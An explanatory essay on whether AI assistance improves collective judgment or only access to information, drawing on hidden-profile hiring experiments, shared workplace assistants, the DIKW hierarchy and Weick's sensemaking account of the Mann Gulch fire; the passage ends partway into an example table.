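# Can AI assistance improve collective judgment, or only access to information?

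## What is the difference between better information and better collective judgment?

Groups such as hiring committees, juries, medical teams and forecasting panels make many of the decisions that matter most to other people. Their members now use large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, to look things up, summarise discussions, suggest answers and sometimes run meetings. Researchers disagree about whether AI helps groups reach sounder conclusions or only helps them reach the same conclusions with less time spent searching.

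In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked committees of three people to choose one of three candidates for a faculty post. Each candidate had ten attributes, rated average, good or exceptional, and the researchers told participants that the best candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings. All three members saw the same four attributes, and the researchers split the other six privately among them, two each. The ratings below are invented, but they fit that design.

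| Exceptional ratings | Four shared attributes | Member 1's private two | Member 2's private two | Member 3's private two | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Candidate B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Candidate C | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Member 1 sees three exceptional ratings for A and two each for B and C, and so favours A. Member 2 sees four for B and Member 3 sees four for C, so an immediate vote would split three ways. If they discuss only the attributes that all three can see, A looks weakest. Yet together their sheets contain all the information they need to see that A is best.

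Psychologists call this a hidden profile: the best option shows only when members combine facts that each holds alone. Groups are bad at it, partly because they spend more of their talk on what everybody already knows. Of the 46 committees that discussed the choice by text chat without help, 15 (32.6%) voted unanimously for the right person, although every member stood to earn a bonus for doing so. A committee that drew a name from a hat and stuck with it would have done about as well. (The comparison is a little harsh, since a committee with two correct votes and one stubborn dissenter counted as a failure.)

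These committees had good information access, which means that members could easily find, retrieve and summarise existing facts, in this case by asking one question. But they lacked good collective judgment. A collective judgment is a conclusion that several people reach together, by discussion, voting or averaging, on a question whose answer nobody can look up. A committee can look up how many papers a candidate has published, but it has to judge whether to hire that candidate. More facts help with that decision only if the group discusses them, believes them and gives them the right weight. Córdova and colleagues review earlier research which found that groups can choose badly even with all the information available, and that people discount facts that go against their first preference.

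Better information and better judgment are harder to separate outside the laboratory. Córdova and colleagues cite the 9/11 Commission, which found that different US agencies each held clues to the plot, but a culture of restricting information kept any one agency from putting them together. A search tool covering every agency's files would have overcome the restriction, but recognising which clues belonged together would still have required judgment. The hiring experiment depends more on access to information than real hiring does, because once all ten attributes are known, the rest is counting. A real committee also has to decide how much good teaching is worth against good research, which can't be settled by counting.

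### Where AI enters a group

An AI adviser gives its answer to a person, who then makes the final decision. In the hiring case, each member might ask a chatbot whom to choose before the meeting. According to *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), research on AI-assisted decisions began with this arrangement and has since moved towards groups. The paper sorts the newer systems by whether they moderate, facilitate, mediate or debate.

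Most of those systems are AI facilitators in a broad sense. A facilitator steers how the group discusses by summarising, prompting quiet members or raising objections, and can do this without judging which candidate is best.

The remaining possibility is to treat the AI as a separate judge. The group and the AI answer without seeing each other's answers, and a rule fixed in advance combines the two. They are kept apart because, as *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) explains, pooling judgments helps when each judge does better than chance and their errors are not highly correlated. Agreement between such judges is then a sign that the answer is correct. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions a person is right 70% of the time and an AI 80%, with independent errors. Both are right in 56% of cases and both wrong in 6%, so when they agree they are right in 56 cases out of 62, or about 90%. If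 the person instead reads the AI's answer first and simply adopts it, the two always agree, but their shared answer is right only 80% of the time, the same as the AI alone.

Existing systems blur these roles. *Who Does What?* (2026), a survey of the roles researchers have assigned to LLMs in decision-making, lists a "consensus generator", which aggregates opinions or helps a group reach consensus. One example is a medical system in which an AI agent, acting as the emergency doctor in charge, combines all the earlier analyses and makes the final care decision, which goes far beyond reminding a quiet colleague to speak.

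People who work with AI in teams notice the difference between help with information and help with judgment. In *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026), a co-design study, students wanted an AI that could switch between advising on strategy, translating between disciplines and challenging the team's view, but they grew uneasy as it moved from organising perspectives to advising or challenging. One participant compared the AI to a consultant and would not count it as a team member, because a consultant does not have to answer for the team's decision as a member does. The study is evidence of what people will accept, but it does not establish which role produces better decisions.

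### How groups use AI in late 2026

Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 38,375 US adults in the summer of 2026 and found that 45% of workers used AI for their work at least once a month. The 9% of workers who said AI saved them eight or more hours a week accounted for more than half of all the hours saved.

Much of this use is solitary, even inside teams. *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal* (Nuñez, 2026) reported in August that most work with AI coding agents happened between one person and one agent, where nobody else could see it. In July, *Report warns employees are increasingly asking AI questions* (Hale, 2026) described employees asking AI the questions they used to ask colleagues. If a member of a hiring committee asks AI instead of the colleague who knows the relevant fact, that colleague never hears the question.

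In 2026 software companies began to sell assistants that a whole team shares. In April OpenAI announced workspace agents, which a team builds once and uses together in ChatGPT or the workplace chat service Slack. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* pitched them for work that depends on "shared context, handoffs, and decisions across teams". Claude Tag followed in June and puts a single Claude into each Slack channel. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), everyone in the channel can see what Claude is working on and pick up where the last person left off, and Claude remembers context and can raise matters unprompted if administrators allow it. Fortune (2026) contrasted this shared assistant with Slack's own Slackbot, which is private to each user. In August Slack Code brought coding agents into channels where colleagues can watch and steer them.

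ChatGPT Space, which OpenAI launched on September 29, mixes the two arrangements. *ChatGPT's new Space wants to replace the copy-paste dance with Google Docs* (Keverenge, 2026) describes shared pages that people and AI edit together, while each collaborator works with their own ChatGPT. *ChatGPT Space is a shared hub for work projects* (Holt, 2026) reports that ChatGPT was also coming to Slack and Microsoft Teams. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion.

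Whether an assistant is private or shared directly affects a group's judgment. Nobody else can check or dispute what a private assistant told one member. In a shared channel, anyone can correct the assistant's mistakes, but everyone also sees the same answer at the same time.

### Four rival claims

Optimists claim that AI improves collective judgment itself. Groups make mistakes even when they have the facts, because there is too much to keep track of, some members stay quiet, and the rest agree too early. A patient chairperson can counter all of this, but most meetings have no trained facilitator. An LLM that follows the conversation might do some of the same work cheaply.

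A more modest view holds that AI only speeds up access to information. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, reports for the polling company Gallup that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, while most see no change in collaboration or mental effort. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* finds the benefits more in individual tasks than in wider workplace systems. These are workers' own reports, and people may not notice if their committee's decisions get better or worse. The experimental evidence for this view comes from *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), in which LLM facilitation led groups to share more information but did not reliably make their decisions more accurate.

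Others argue that AI makes collective judgment worse, and that this can happen even when the AI is good. The average of many guesses tends to be accurate because individual errors cancel out. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI assistance as a new form of social influence, in which many people privately consult a single, authoritative, always available source. If they all rely on it, they share its errors, which no longer cancel out. Every member could become more accurate while the group becomes no more accurate, or even less accurate. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, similarly warn that the interdependence that lets people and machines complement each other can also produce correlated errors.

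Finally, AI may replace the group's judgment with its own. In a study of classroom debate teams, *Breaking Barriers or Building Dependency?* (2025), one student complained that the summary, which should have come from the team's discussion, had become "reading from AI's script". Another found that once the team had built on the AI's framework, members felt the theory was already complete and resisted new ideas. This kind of replacement can still improve the group's answers. A panel of forecasters that copied an AI more accurate than its own members would score better than before, though it would add nothing to the AI's forecasts.

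### What evidence could separate them

The claims predict different results in three kinds of test.

| Claim | Accuracy on questions with known answers | Accuracy when the AI holds no facts about the case | The group's accuracy after the AI is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves judgment | Rises | Still rises | At or above the starting level |
| AI only speeds access | Rises only if the group lacked facts | No change | Back to the starting level |
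| AI makes judgment worse | Falls, or rises less than members' own accuracy | No gain, or a fall | At or below the starting level |
| AI replaces judgment | Moves to the AI's own level, high or low | No gain, as there is no informed answer to copy | At or below the starting level |

Tests need known answers because participants' satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a group decided correctly. Córdova and colleagues tried two kinds of facilitator, one that messaged each member privately and one that addressed the whole group. Participants rated the shared facilitator higher on seven of eight measures by a statistically significant margin, yet the two produced the same number of correct decisions. To detect whether the AI has replaced the group's judgment, researchers also need the AI's score when it works alone, since a group that has adopted its answers will get the same score. Many real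 decisions never have a known correct answer, so the test covers only part of what committees do.

Withholding the facts from the AI is the best test of the claim that it only improves access to information. The facilitator in the hiring experiment could read the chat but had neither the candidates' ratings nor the answer, so it had no hidden facts to pass on and no informed choice for members to copy. With either a shared or a private facilitator, 26 of 46 committees chose correctly (56.5%), against 15 of 46 without one. The AI could still have improved access to what members had already said, because a summary makes it easier to find a colleague's comment from ten minutes earlier. But the number of facts shared counts against access as the full explanation. Committees with private facilitators brought out an average of 1.9 of the six private facts about the best candidate, hardly more than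 the 1.7 of unaided committees, yet they chose correctly just as often as committees with the shared facilitator, which brought out 2.3.

With so few committees, the estimate is compatible with anything from a slight gain to a very large one. Facilitated committees were also more likely to reach a unanimous vote of any kind, and only unanimous votes could count as correct, so part of the gain may come from a last dissenter giving in to the majority.

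Testing people after the AI is taken away shows whether they learned from it, only did better while they had it, or became worse at working without it. The evidence so far conflicts, and most of it comes from individuals rather than groups. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) includes a reading comprehension experiment with 168 participants, about half of whom had an AI until the last three problems. On those problems, which everyone did unaided, participants who had the AI earlier solved 76% and those who never had it solved 89%. The first group also skipped more problems. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no such harm. Its participants did a workplace-style task and then answered follow-up questions without the assistant, and having used it modestly improved the answers of the less educated participants.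 But the questions were about the task they had just finished, and that knowledge is easier to carry over than a skill.

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports that AI users did much better while they had help but showed no reliable advantage afterwards. Those who scored highest with the AI tended to score lower without it (a correlation of −0.31 among 97 people). AI users also rated their own unaided success higher than people who had never had the AI rated theirs.

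Researchers have tested groups less often than individuals after removing assistance. Yasseri and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Shirado and others in which pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles with varying braking and steering assistance. After the assistance was switched off, the researchers found effects on reciprocity, the drivers' willingness to give way in turn, that a score for immediate performance would have missed. However, the experiment tested coordination rather than judgment. Córdova and colleagues studied committees of strangers who met once, so their experiment cannot show what happens when a standing team loses an AI facilitator after a year. They do warn that such a team could lose the ability to organise itself.

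## Does enough information add up to knowledge and wisdom?

Information professionals often picture data, information, knowledge, and wisdom as a pyramid called the DIKW hierarchy, with data at the bottom and wisdom at the top. According to the model, people make each level out of the one below. If that is right, a chatbot that gives a committee more and better information also gives it the raw material for better judgment, which then only needs further processing.

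The idea is older than the diagram. In *The Rock* (1934), T. S. Eliot asked "Where is the wisdom we have lost in knowledge?" and then asked the same about the knowledge lost in information. He was mourning a loss at every step, nearly the reverse of the gain the pyramid came to represent. Several writers on management and systems proposed versions in the 1980s. The one that lasted came from Russell Ackoff, a management consultant and former Wharton professor, who presented it in a 1988 address to a society of systems researchers and published it the next year as "From Data to Wisdom". Bernstein, in *The Data-Information-Knowledge-Wisdom Hierarchy and its Antithesis*, describes Ackoff's outlook as a manager's rather than a scholar's. Ackoff wanted to explain how people gain control over an organisation, and left out how they inquire and discover.

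### Ackoff's levels

*The Knowledge Pyramid* (Frické, 2019) uses an unmanned weather station to illustrate what data are. Suppose a cooperative of apple growers has one in its orchard. It records the lowest temperature each night in April, when the trees are in blossom and a hard frost can destroy the crop. These thirty readings can serve as an example at every level of the pyramid.

| Level | What Ackoff meant by it | In the orchard |
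|---|---|---|
| Data | Symbols that represent observed properties of things and events | Thirty nightly lows, from 9 °C down to −3 °C |
| Information | Data that someone has processed into an answer to a question such as who, when or how many | Five nights fell below freezing, two of them to −3 °C |
| Knowledge | Know-how, which turns information into instructions | Light the heaters when the temperature reaches −2 °C |
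| Wisdom | Judgment of what an act is worth, including its long-term consequences | Stop heating, and replant the slope with trees that flower later |

Ackoff thought that data had no value until somebody used them, and that data and information therefore differ in function, not structure. "−3 °C" is a datum while it sits in the station's log, and becomes information once a grower asks how cold it got on the twelfth. Other answers have to be calculated, such as the number of nights below zero, which no single line of the log contains. Processing usually discards most of the material, which is why the pyramid narrows as it rises. Ackoff estimated that the human mind consists of about 40% data, 30% information, 20% knowledge, 10% understanding, and virtually no wisdom. Frické remarks that these figures seem to have no basis.

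Ackoff used "knowledge" to mean knowing how a system works well enough to control it. A grower with that knowledge hears "minus two and falling" and gives an order. Ackoff also placed a fifth level, understanding, between knowledge and wisdom. It appears in the percentages but not in the table. Bernstein explains it as the ability to assess and correct errors, such as working out why the heaters failed to save the lower rows. Most later versions of the pyramid leave it out.

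Ackoff described wisdom as adding value, which takes judgment, rather than as a further refinement of the same material. The value of an act depends on who performs it, because ethical and aesthetic values are "unique and personal". Computers might store and process everything on the levels below wisdom, but Ackoff concluded that people could never hand the production of wisdom over to automata.

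So Ackoff never held that enough information adds up to wisdom, but others sold the hierarchy that way. In a trade-magazine column, *The great chain of knowledge*, Weinberger (2000) complained that vendors of knowledge-management software, which stores and shares what an organisation's staff know, were advertising their products as going beyond knowledge to wisdom. Weinberger thought it would have been enough to make people "a little smarter".

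### Readings that already depend on theory

The climb has a problem at the outset, because even the data depend on theory. The station's sensor registers the electrical resistance of a piece of metal, and its makers used a theory of how resistance varies with temperature to convert that into degrees. Frické makes the point with a voltmeter. The datum is that the circuit is at 2 volts, but an observer sees only a needle pointing to 2 and needs a theory of the instrument to connect the two.

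The growers also chose to hang the sensor at head height, log the nightly low and ignore the humidity, because they already believed that the coldest hour of the night kills blossom. Philosophers of science call data "theory-laden" for this reason. Tuomi (1999), in *Data Is More Than Knowledge*, concluded that the usual hierarchy is reversed, because people need knowledge before they can pick out information, and need both before they can record data.

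Tuomi is surely right that nobody collects data without some prior idea of what matters. But completely reversing the pyramid also has a problem, since the growers presumably learned that frost kills blossom by watching it happen. And the theory an instrument relies on is usually different from the theory people use it to test. The physics of electrical resistance does not depend on any belief about apples, so a grower can still learn from the log that a belief is wrong. Frické concludes that knowledge influences what people count as data and that data help to build knowledge, which seems closer to the truth than either the pyramid or its reversal.

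### From readings to general statements

*The knowledge pyramid* (Frické, 2009) argues that the hierarchy is unsound and contains a central logical error. Database entries are simple statements that can be expressed in logic using only "there is" and "and", such as "there is a night, it was 12 April, and its low was −3 °C". But much information is more general. Frické's example, "all rattlesnakes are dangerous", needs the word "all", and no number of entries about individual rattlesnakes entails it.

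Even a simple count can require knowledge that the data doesn't contain. If a weather station's log shows five nights below freezing, we can conclude that there were exactly five only if the log covers every night. The readings themselves don't show whether it does, so someone who knows the station never broke down has to add that information.

Frické's argument rules out deducing general truths from readings, but readings might still make them probable, which is all that most statisticians want. Suppose the five frosts came on the only five clear, windless nights of the month. A grower might treat such nights as independent and, not knowing how often they bring frost, start by counting every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *k* frosts in *k* such nights, the probability that the next *m* will all bring frost is (*k* + 1) / (*k* + *m* + 1). With five frosts, the probability of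 a sixth is 6/7, or about 86%. The probability of a hundred more in a row is 6/106, or under 6%, and the probability of an endless run is zero, however many frosts the grower has already seen.

On that starting assumption, the readings support a prediction about the next clear night quite well but don't support the universal statement at all. Growers who are confident of the universal statement have a reason that isn't in the log. They know that on clear nights the ground loses heat to the open sky, and that without wind no warmer air mixes down from above.

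The log may also be wrong. Van Meter (2020), in *Revising the DIKW Pyramid and the Real Relationship Between Data, Information, Knowledge*, objects that the pyramid makes no allowance for false data, and that accumulating more of it may reduce knowledge. In 2017, fake posts and reviews alone made a restaurant that did not exist the most sought-after reservation in London for two weeks. Van Meter would replace the pyramid with a diagram of overlapping circles, in which information could become knowledge but need not. Under Frické's definition, false data are not data at all, just as counterfeit money is not money. That definition is tidy, but it doesn't help someone using the log, because a reading from a broken sensor looks like any other.

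### From information to knowing what to do

To get from "five nights fell below freezing" to "light the heaters at −2 °C", the growers need to know the temperature at which apple blossom dies, which the station never recorded. They may have learned it from experiments or from bad years. A defender of the pyramid can reply that they should add records of blossom damage to the data, and that seems fair, since the pyramid doesn't limit which data they can include. But more records would not give anyone the skill to carry out the instruction, which includes knowing where to put heaters on uneven ground. Frické compares this skill to riding a bicycle. A coach can pass on useful facts, such as the need to put weight on the outside pedal in a corner, but riders cannot state most of what they know (philosophers call this tacit knowledge).

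Unlike cycling, much know-how can be written down as rules, such as those for solving a quadratic equation or bidding at bridge. A thermostat can carry out the rule "light the heaters at −2 °C". Frické advises leaving skill out of the model and counting as knowledge only what people can state, including rules. Information and knowledge then become nearly the same thing, so moving from one to the other is easy but no longer leads to a higher level.

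How hard it is to get from information to knowledge and wisdom therefore depends on what the words mean, and specialists do not agree on that. Zins (2007) collected 130 definitions of data, information and knowledge from 45 scholars. The count itself shows little about disagreement, because 45 people who each defined all three terms would produce 135. More importantly, DAMA Finland, an association of data managers, notes that the definitions differ even on whether the three things exist inside people or in external objects such as documents, and that one writer's "information" can be another's "knowledge". This means a writer can make the step from one level to the next look smooth by switching definitions partway through.

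Weinberger thinks the mistake lies in the idea of filtering. In a 2010 article that Frické quotes, Weinberger wrote that people reach knowledge by being curious, by talking with others and by being wrong more often than right, and that "it is the knowing process that first decides which information is relevant". *What's greater than knowledge?* (Weinberger, 2015) gives the example of watching a lunar eclipse with a group. Weinberger knew that the Earth casts its shadow on the Moon, but the group asked why the part in shadow was still visible if the Earth was blocking the light, and whether the shadow always goes straight across. Weinberger could not answer, and concluded that understanding means seeing how the things one knows connect. Filtering would not have supplied the missing connections, and Weinberger had not noticed they were missing until the group asked.

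This is a convincing description of how people come to know things, but it doesn't explain what supports a belief once they hold it. The growers may have quarrelled for years before settling on −2 °C and still be able to check the figure against the log and the harvest. The pyramid could still be a rough account of how beliefs are checked, even though it is a poor guide to where ideas come from.

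Hardly anyone defends the step from knowledge to wisdom. Weinberger pointed out in the column from 2000 that if wisdom came after knowledge, colleges would be full of wise people, and he guessed that it was more likely to come after experience. Hoppe and colleagues, whom Frické cites, would remove wisdom from the pyramid because they consider it a different kind of thing. The orchard example suggests that they are right. The cooperative could use thirty years of flawless readings to work out how often it will need the heaters and roughly how much fuel replanting would save, but not how much the saving matters to a member who wants to keep a grandparent's trees, or to the village downwind that breathes the smoke.

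### Collecting first and asking later

Frické also objects on practical grounds that believing in the pyramid gives a company a reason to store whatever data it can, in the hope that the data will one day become information. The philosopher Karl Popper told a story about a man who spent his life writing down everything he could observe and left the notebooks to the Royal Society as evidence. Popper argued that the notebooks would be useless because the man had no question in mind when he chose what to write.

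Searching a heap of information for patterns can mislead. Frické cites a 2006 study in which testing many hypotheses at once produced spurious links between astrological signs and health. If researchers test twelve signs against a hundred illnesses at the usual 5% threshold, they should expect about sixty "significant" links even if the signs have no effect on health.

Old records do sometimes answer new questions. Climate researchers rely on temperatures that observers recorded generations ago for other reasons. But those observers had a purpose, and they usually noted where and how they measured. The numbers would be much harder to use without those notes. In any case, the complaint is about a habit that the pyramid encourages, and someone could accept the pyramid without falling into the habit.

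### The pyramid as a management tool

The hierarchy has many faults but is widely accepted. *The wisdom hierarchy* (Rowley, 2007) reviewed widely read textbooks and described it as a fundamental, widely recognised and "taken-for-granted" part of the field. This doesn't show that the model is true, but a diagram that teachers keep using probably helps some people. Bernstein finds it valuable for teaching and suggests that people can also use it in reverse, tracing a piece of wisdom back to its sources. The cooperative could do this with the decision to replant by asking which rule it relied on, which counts lay behind the rule and which readings lay behind the counts. Even so, Bernstein thinks it is wrong to assume that the model accurately reflects how knowledge develops.

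Murray Jennex, a knowledge-management researcher, offers a better defence, which Frické reports. For Jennex the pyramid is a product of knowledge management and not a feature of reality. An organisation is not trying to capture all knowledge, only the particular knowledge that it needs for particular tasks. (Jennex and a co-author, Summer Bartczak, went on to suggest that the true proportions are the other way round, with more knowledge than information and more information than data.)

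The orchard runs well on these terms because the growers have already decided to save the blossom, and they know what kills it and where to hang the sensor. Readings lead to alerts, and alerts lead to orders. The hiring experiment described earlier was similar, since the researchers had settled in advance what made one candidate better than another. Jennex's defence holds in such cases because people had already done the hard part, choosing the goal and the question. Where they have not, Williams (2014), in *Models metaphors and symbols for information and knowledge systems*, seems right to warn that the hierarchy can lead to poor design.

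### A machine that summarises, and one that infers

Suppose the cooperative gives its April log to an AI and asks for a summary before a meeting. "The average nightly low was 4 °C" could be accurate, but it would leave members thinking the month was harmless when two nights had reached −3 °C. A useful summary has to start from whether the blossom survived. The member who writes the request may supply that question, or the AI may guess that growers care about frost. Either way, a judgment about relevance has shaped what members see before the discussion begins.

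This is a problem for the modest view that AI only speeds up access to information. If Weinberger and Tuomi are right that people need some knowledge to recognise what is relevant, then whoever selects the information also makes part of the judgment. A group that reads the summary but not the log has handed over that part, possibly without noticing. The selection is not neutral, though it may be better or worse than the one the group would have made.

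The critique does not show that an AI can never get beyond information. Frické's logical argument starts from single records like those in databases. Large language models learn from text, which is full of general statements, explanations, rules and arguments about what is worth doing. A grower can ask one at what temperature apple blossom dies and get an answer that no thermometer log contains. The model can also reason that cold air sinks, so a sensor at head height will miss the coldest blossom, and that the growers should hang a second one near the ground for a week. Tuomi, Weinberger and Frické wrote before chatbots of this kind reached the public in late 2022, and the software they had in mind could fairly be described as only storing and retrieving information.

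Frické's argument also applies to people. Like a computer, the growers cannot deduce a universal statement from five frosty nights. They guess at an explanation and test it, and nothing in his argument implies that only humans can do this. Experiments are needed to find out whether a particular model guesses well. The claim that AI cannot contribute to judgment because it processes information assumes that the pyramid's levels are separate, which the critics deny.

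Ackoff's claim about automata needs a different answer, because it rests on values, not logic. Part of what Ackoff called wisdom is seeing the long-term consequences of an act, which is a kind of prediction, and machines can predict. The other part is deciding what those consequences are worth, which Ackoff thought depends on the person who acts. An AI can list what each grower stands to gain or lose from replanting, and may explain a shy member's reasons better than the member would. It could also recommend a decision. But if Ackoff is right that values are personal, the recommendation has to be based on somebody's values, and each of the cooperative's twelve members has different ones.

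A wise member who tried to decide for the other eleven would face the same difficulty, so the machine is not its source. Ackoff's percentages describe the contents of a single human mind. The pyramid has no level for several people to reach a conclusion together when they have read the same log but want different things from the orchard.

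## How do groups make sense of unclear situations?

The apple growers knew their problem was frost, and a thermometer could help them with it. But groups often have to act before they know what sort of problem they face, so they can't tell which facts to look up. Researchers use the term "sensemaking" for how people turn an unclear situation into an account they can act on.

Karl Weick (1936–2026), an organisational psychologist at the University of Michigan, developed the best-known theory of how groups make sense of unclear situations, beginning with *The Social Psychology of Organizing* in 1969. Tsoukas, Patriotta and colleagues (2020), in *On the way to Ithaka*, credit that book with shifting their field from studying organisations as fixed objects to studying organising as something people have to keep doing. Using a forest fire as his main example, Weick thought that a group can fail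 before it reaches any decision, because its members have lost the shared account of the situation that they need to know what there is to decide.

### Thirteen deaths at Mann Gulch

In *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations*, Weick (1993) re-examined a 1949 fire that killed 13 men at Mann Gulch, Montana, using evidence from Norman Maclean's book *Young Men and Fire*.

Fifteen smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute into remote country, landed on the south side of the gulch on a day when the temperature reached 97 °F (36 °C). Their radio smashed when its parachute failed to open. They met a ranger who had been fighting the fire alone for four hours, ate supper, and set off at about 5:10 p.m. The foreman, Wag Dodge, scouted ahead with the ranger and disliked the thick forest there. He told his second in command, William Hellman, to lead the others across to the north side and down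 towards the river. Dodge rejoined them at 5:40 and then saw that the fire had crossed the gulch 200 yards ahead and was coming towards them.

Dodge turned the men around and led them up a 76% slope (about 37 degrees) through tall dry grass. Flames 30 feet high were soon covering some 200 yards a minute. Dodge shouted to the men to drop their tools. Then he lit a fire in the grass in front of them and ordered them to lie down in the patch it had burned, where the main fire would have nothing left to burn. None of them did, and they ran for the ridge instead. Two of them, Sallee and Rumsey, got through a crevice in the rock and lived. Dodge survived by staying in the burned patch.

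The crew had landed expecting a "10:00 fire", one that firefighters can surround by ten the next morning, because the spotters on the plane had judged it to be one. Much of what they saw afterwards didn't fit, but men who doubted their own perceptions could usually look at how a colleague was behaving and conclude that things were under control. The flames on the opposite slope looked fierce, yet one smokejumper was taking photographs of them, and Dodge and the ranger had stopped for a meal.

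### Would more facts have saved them?

More information probably would have helped the crew at Mann Gulch at one point. Only Dodge, the foreman, saw the fire jump the gulch, so the others didn't understand why he turned away from the river, and a brief explanation might have cleared that up. At the end, the men had the most useful information available, because Dodge was standing beside the patch he had burned and telling them to join him, but they couldn't make sense of it. As far as they could see, he had just lit a second fire across their only way out, and a better estimate of the first fire's speed would have given them one more reason to run.

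The men would presumably have lain down if they had practised the escape fire, and firefighters have since learned the tactic. So knowledge mattered, but the crew needed to share it before the emergency. Weick concluded that the men did not choose badly among options they understood. He wrote that "there is nothing to decide" until people have some idea of what is happening.

Weick blamed the crew's organisation as well as its beliefs. Hellman normally worked at the back, where he repeated orders and checked that the men had understood them. When he went to the front, he was doing an unfamiliar job and nobody was doing his usual one. The men were near strangers, strung out along a hillside in deafening noise. Then Dodge told them to throw away their tools, which weakened their identity as firefighters, and his last order sounded to them as if he had "gone nuts". Weick took from Freud the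 idea that panic follows a group's breakup rather than causing it. He pointed out that Sallee and Rumsey, who stayed together, kept their fear under control.

The evidence for all this is thinner than the story's fame suggests. Maclean started collecting documents in 1976, more than twenty years after Dodge died. When Sallee and Rumsey walked the gulch with Maclean in 1978, physical traces showed that they remembered the minutes before they reached safety, which the theory is about, less accurately than what came after. Nobody can know what the 13 dead men were thinking. *Error and Blame, part 1* (2015), a blog post about Weick's influence, raises the worry that much theory and practical advice depends on his analysis of Mann Gulch being right. Running uphill may also have been a sensible gamble, since it saved two men. The case works better as an illustration of how a shared account can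 fail than as proof that this failure killed the 13 men.

### Weick's seven properties

Weick listed seven properties of sensemaking in his 1995 book, *Sensemaking in Organizations*. Louisiana State Civil Service's *Weick Sensemaking With Disruptions* explains most of them in a sentence or two each. Weick wrote the list after his paper on the fire, but the fire illustrates the properties well.

| Property | Meaning | At Mann Gulch |
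|---|---|---|
| Identity | People interpret events through their sense of who they are | Without tools, the men were unsure they were still firefighters |
| Retrospect | People understand what they have done by looking back on it | Supper, once over, looked like a sign that the fire was small |
| Enactment | People create part of the situation that they then interpret | Taking photographs made the fire look harmless to others |
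| Social contact | People work out meanings with others, or with others in mind | Noise, smoke and distance stopped the men comparing impressions |
| Continuity | The process never stops | The fire changed faster than the men could explain it |
| Extracted cues | People build an account from a few details | A meal and a camera outweighed the flames |
| Plausibility | People settle for an account that seems reasonable | A 10:00 fire fitted the crew's past experience |

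The theory puts plausibility before accuracy because people usually have to act before they can be sure. A rough account lets them start acting, and what happens next gives them better information. Butcher, writing for the Academy of Management after Weick's death, quotes the management scholar Sally Maitlis, who says leaders often can't think their way to clarity in advance, so they should run small experiments that produce better evidence. She warns that the first plausible story can relieve people's anxiety, so they stop looking.

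Enactment, the least familiar idea on the list, is Weick's term for how people's actions shape the situations they then interpret. In early 2020, for example, a government that tested only travellers for Covid would have found the virus only in travellers. Weick (2020), in *Sensemaking, Organizing, and Surpassing*, describes a harder case from intensive care. If doctors predict that babies born at 22 or 23 weeks will almost certainly die, they may withdraw life support. The babies then die, and the records support the prediction. The doctors' belief has produced part of the evidence for it, even though nobody has lied or miscounted. As Tsoukas and colleagues explain, an organisation stores the accounts that seemed to work and uses them to choose what to notice next time, so it can end up seeing only what fits its own accounts.

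The social property bears most directly on AI. Weick liked to ask, "How can I know what I think until I see what I say?" People often find out what they believe by trying to explain it to someone else, who then responds. If every committee member arrives with a view that an assistant has already put into good prose, the members may do less of this. Typing a half-formed thought to a chatbot is also a way of seeing what one says, but colleagues don't hear the thought at the stage when they could most easily have changed it.

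### When is a plausible account true?

Weick's theory describes how people arrive at an account of a situation, but it is of very little use for judging whether the account is true. In the 1979 edition of his first book, he wrote that when someone imposes a construction on a stream of experience, it is "nonsense to say that the construction is wrong or right". In his view, people can say at most that other interpretations exist and open up more interesting possibilities.

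This is hard to reconcile with Weick's own cases. The Mann Gulch fire was not a 10:00 fire, and Weick himself called the crew's belief an illusion. In the 2020 essay he praises Scott Snook's study of how two F-15 pilots shot down two friendly helicopters over Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. Snook found it more revealing to ask what the situation meant to the pilots than to ask why they decided to fire. That is a fair and humane way to understand the pilots, but the helicopters were friendly whatever the pilots believed, and the incident is only worth studying because they were wrong.

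Weick's defence would come from pragmatism, the school of philosophy he drew on, which treats a belief as true if it proves good to act on. By that standard the crew's belief about the fire was false, but this became clear only at 5:56 p.m., and a group choosing between two plausible accounts needs help earlier. Weick's practical answer was to believe and doubt at once, and his example is a 1991 safety protocol for fighting wildland fires. Crews act on their reading of the fire by posting lookouts and keeping in contact, and they allow for being wrong by marking at least two escape routes and a safety zone.

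This seems good advice, and it makes mistakes less harmful, but it doesn't make them easier to recognise. It also didn't end such disasters. In 2013, 19 firefighters died at Yarnell Hill, Arizona. Parrish, Clark and Holloway (2020), in *The collapse of sensemaking at Yarnell Hill*, returned to Weick's theory to study those deaths. They concentrated on enactment because they thought researchers had focused too much on the steps that follow it.

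Weick accepted some criticism of the theory. In *Organizing and the Process of Sensemaking*, Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (2005) called for a version that focused more on the future and less on the past, and that paid more attention to emotion and to how people persuade one another. None of these changes would provide a way to test whether an interpretation is true.

### Frames and the facts that break them

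The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues gave facts a more active role. In *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2*, Klein, Moon and Hoffman (2006) observe that people always bring some viewpoint to events, however minimal, and call this viewpoint a frame. In a fuller account, Klein and others (2007) define a frame as an "explanatory structure", such as a story, map, script or plan. The frame connects and filters the data, while the data bring a frame to mind and help to build it. A surprising fact can make people doubt their frame. The US Army funded some of this research, including *FOCUS* (Sieck, Klein and colleagues, 2007).

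In an invented example, a 74-year-old woman had a hip operation two days ago, and four things on her chart worry her medical team.

| On the chart | If she has had too much morphine | If she has a chest infection |
|---|---|---|
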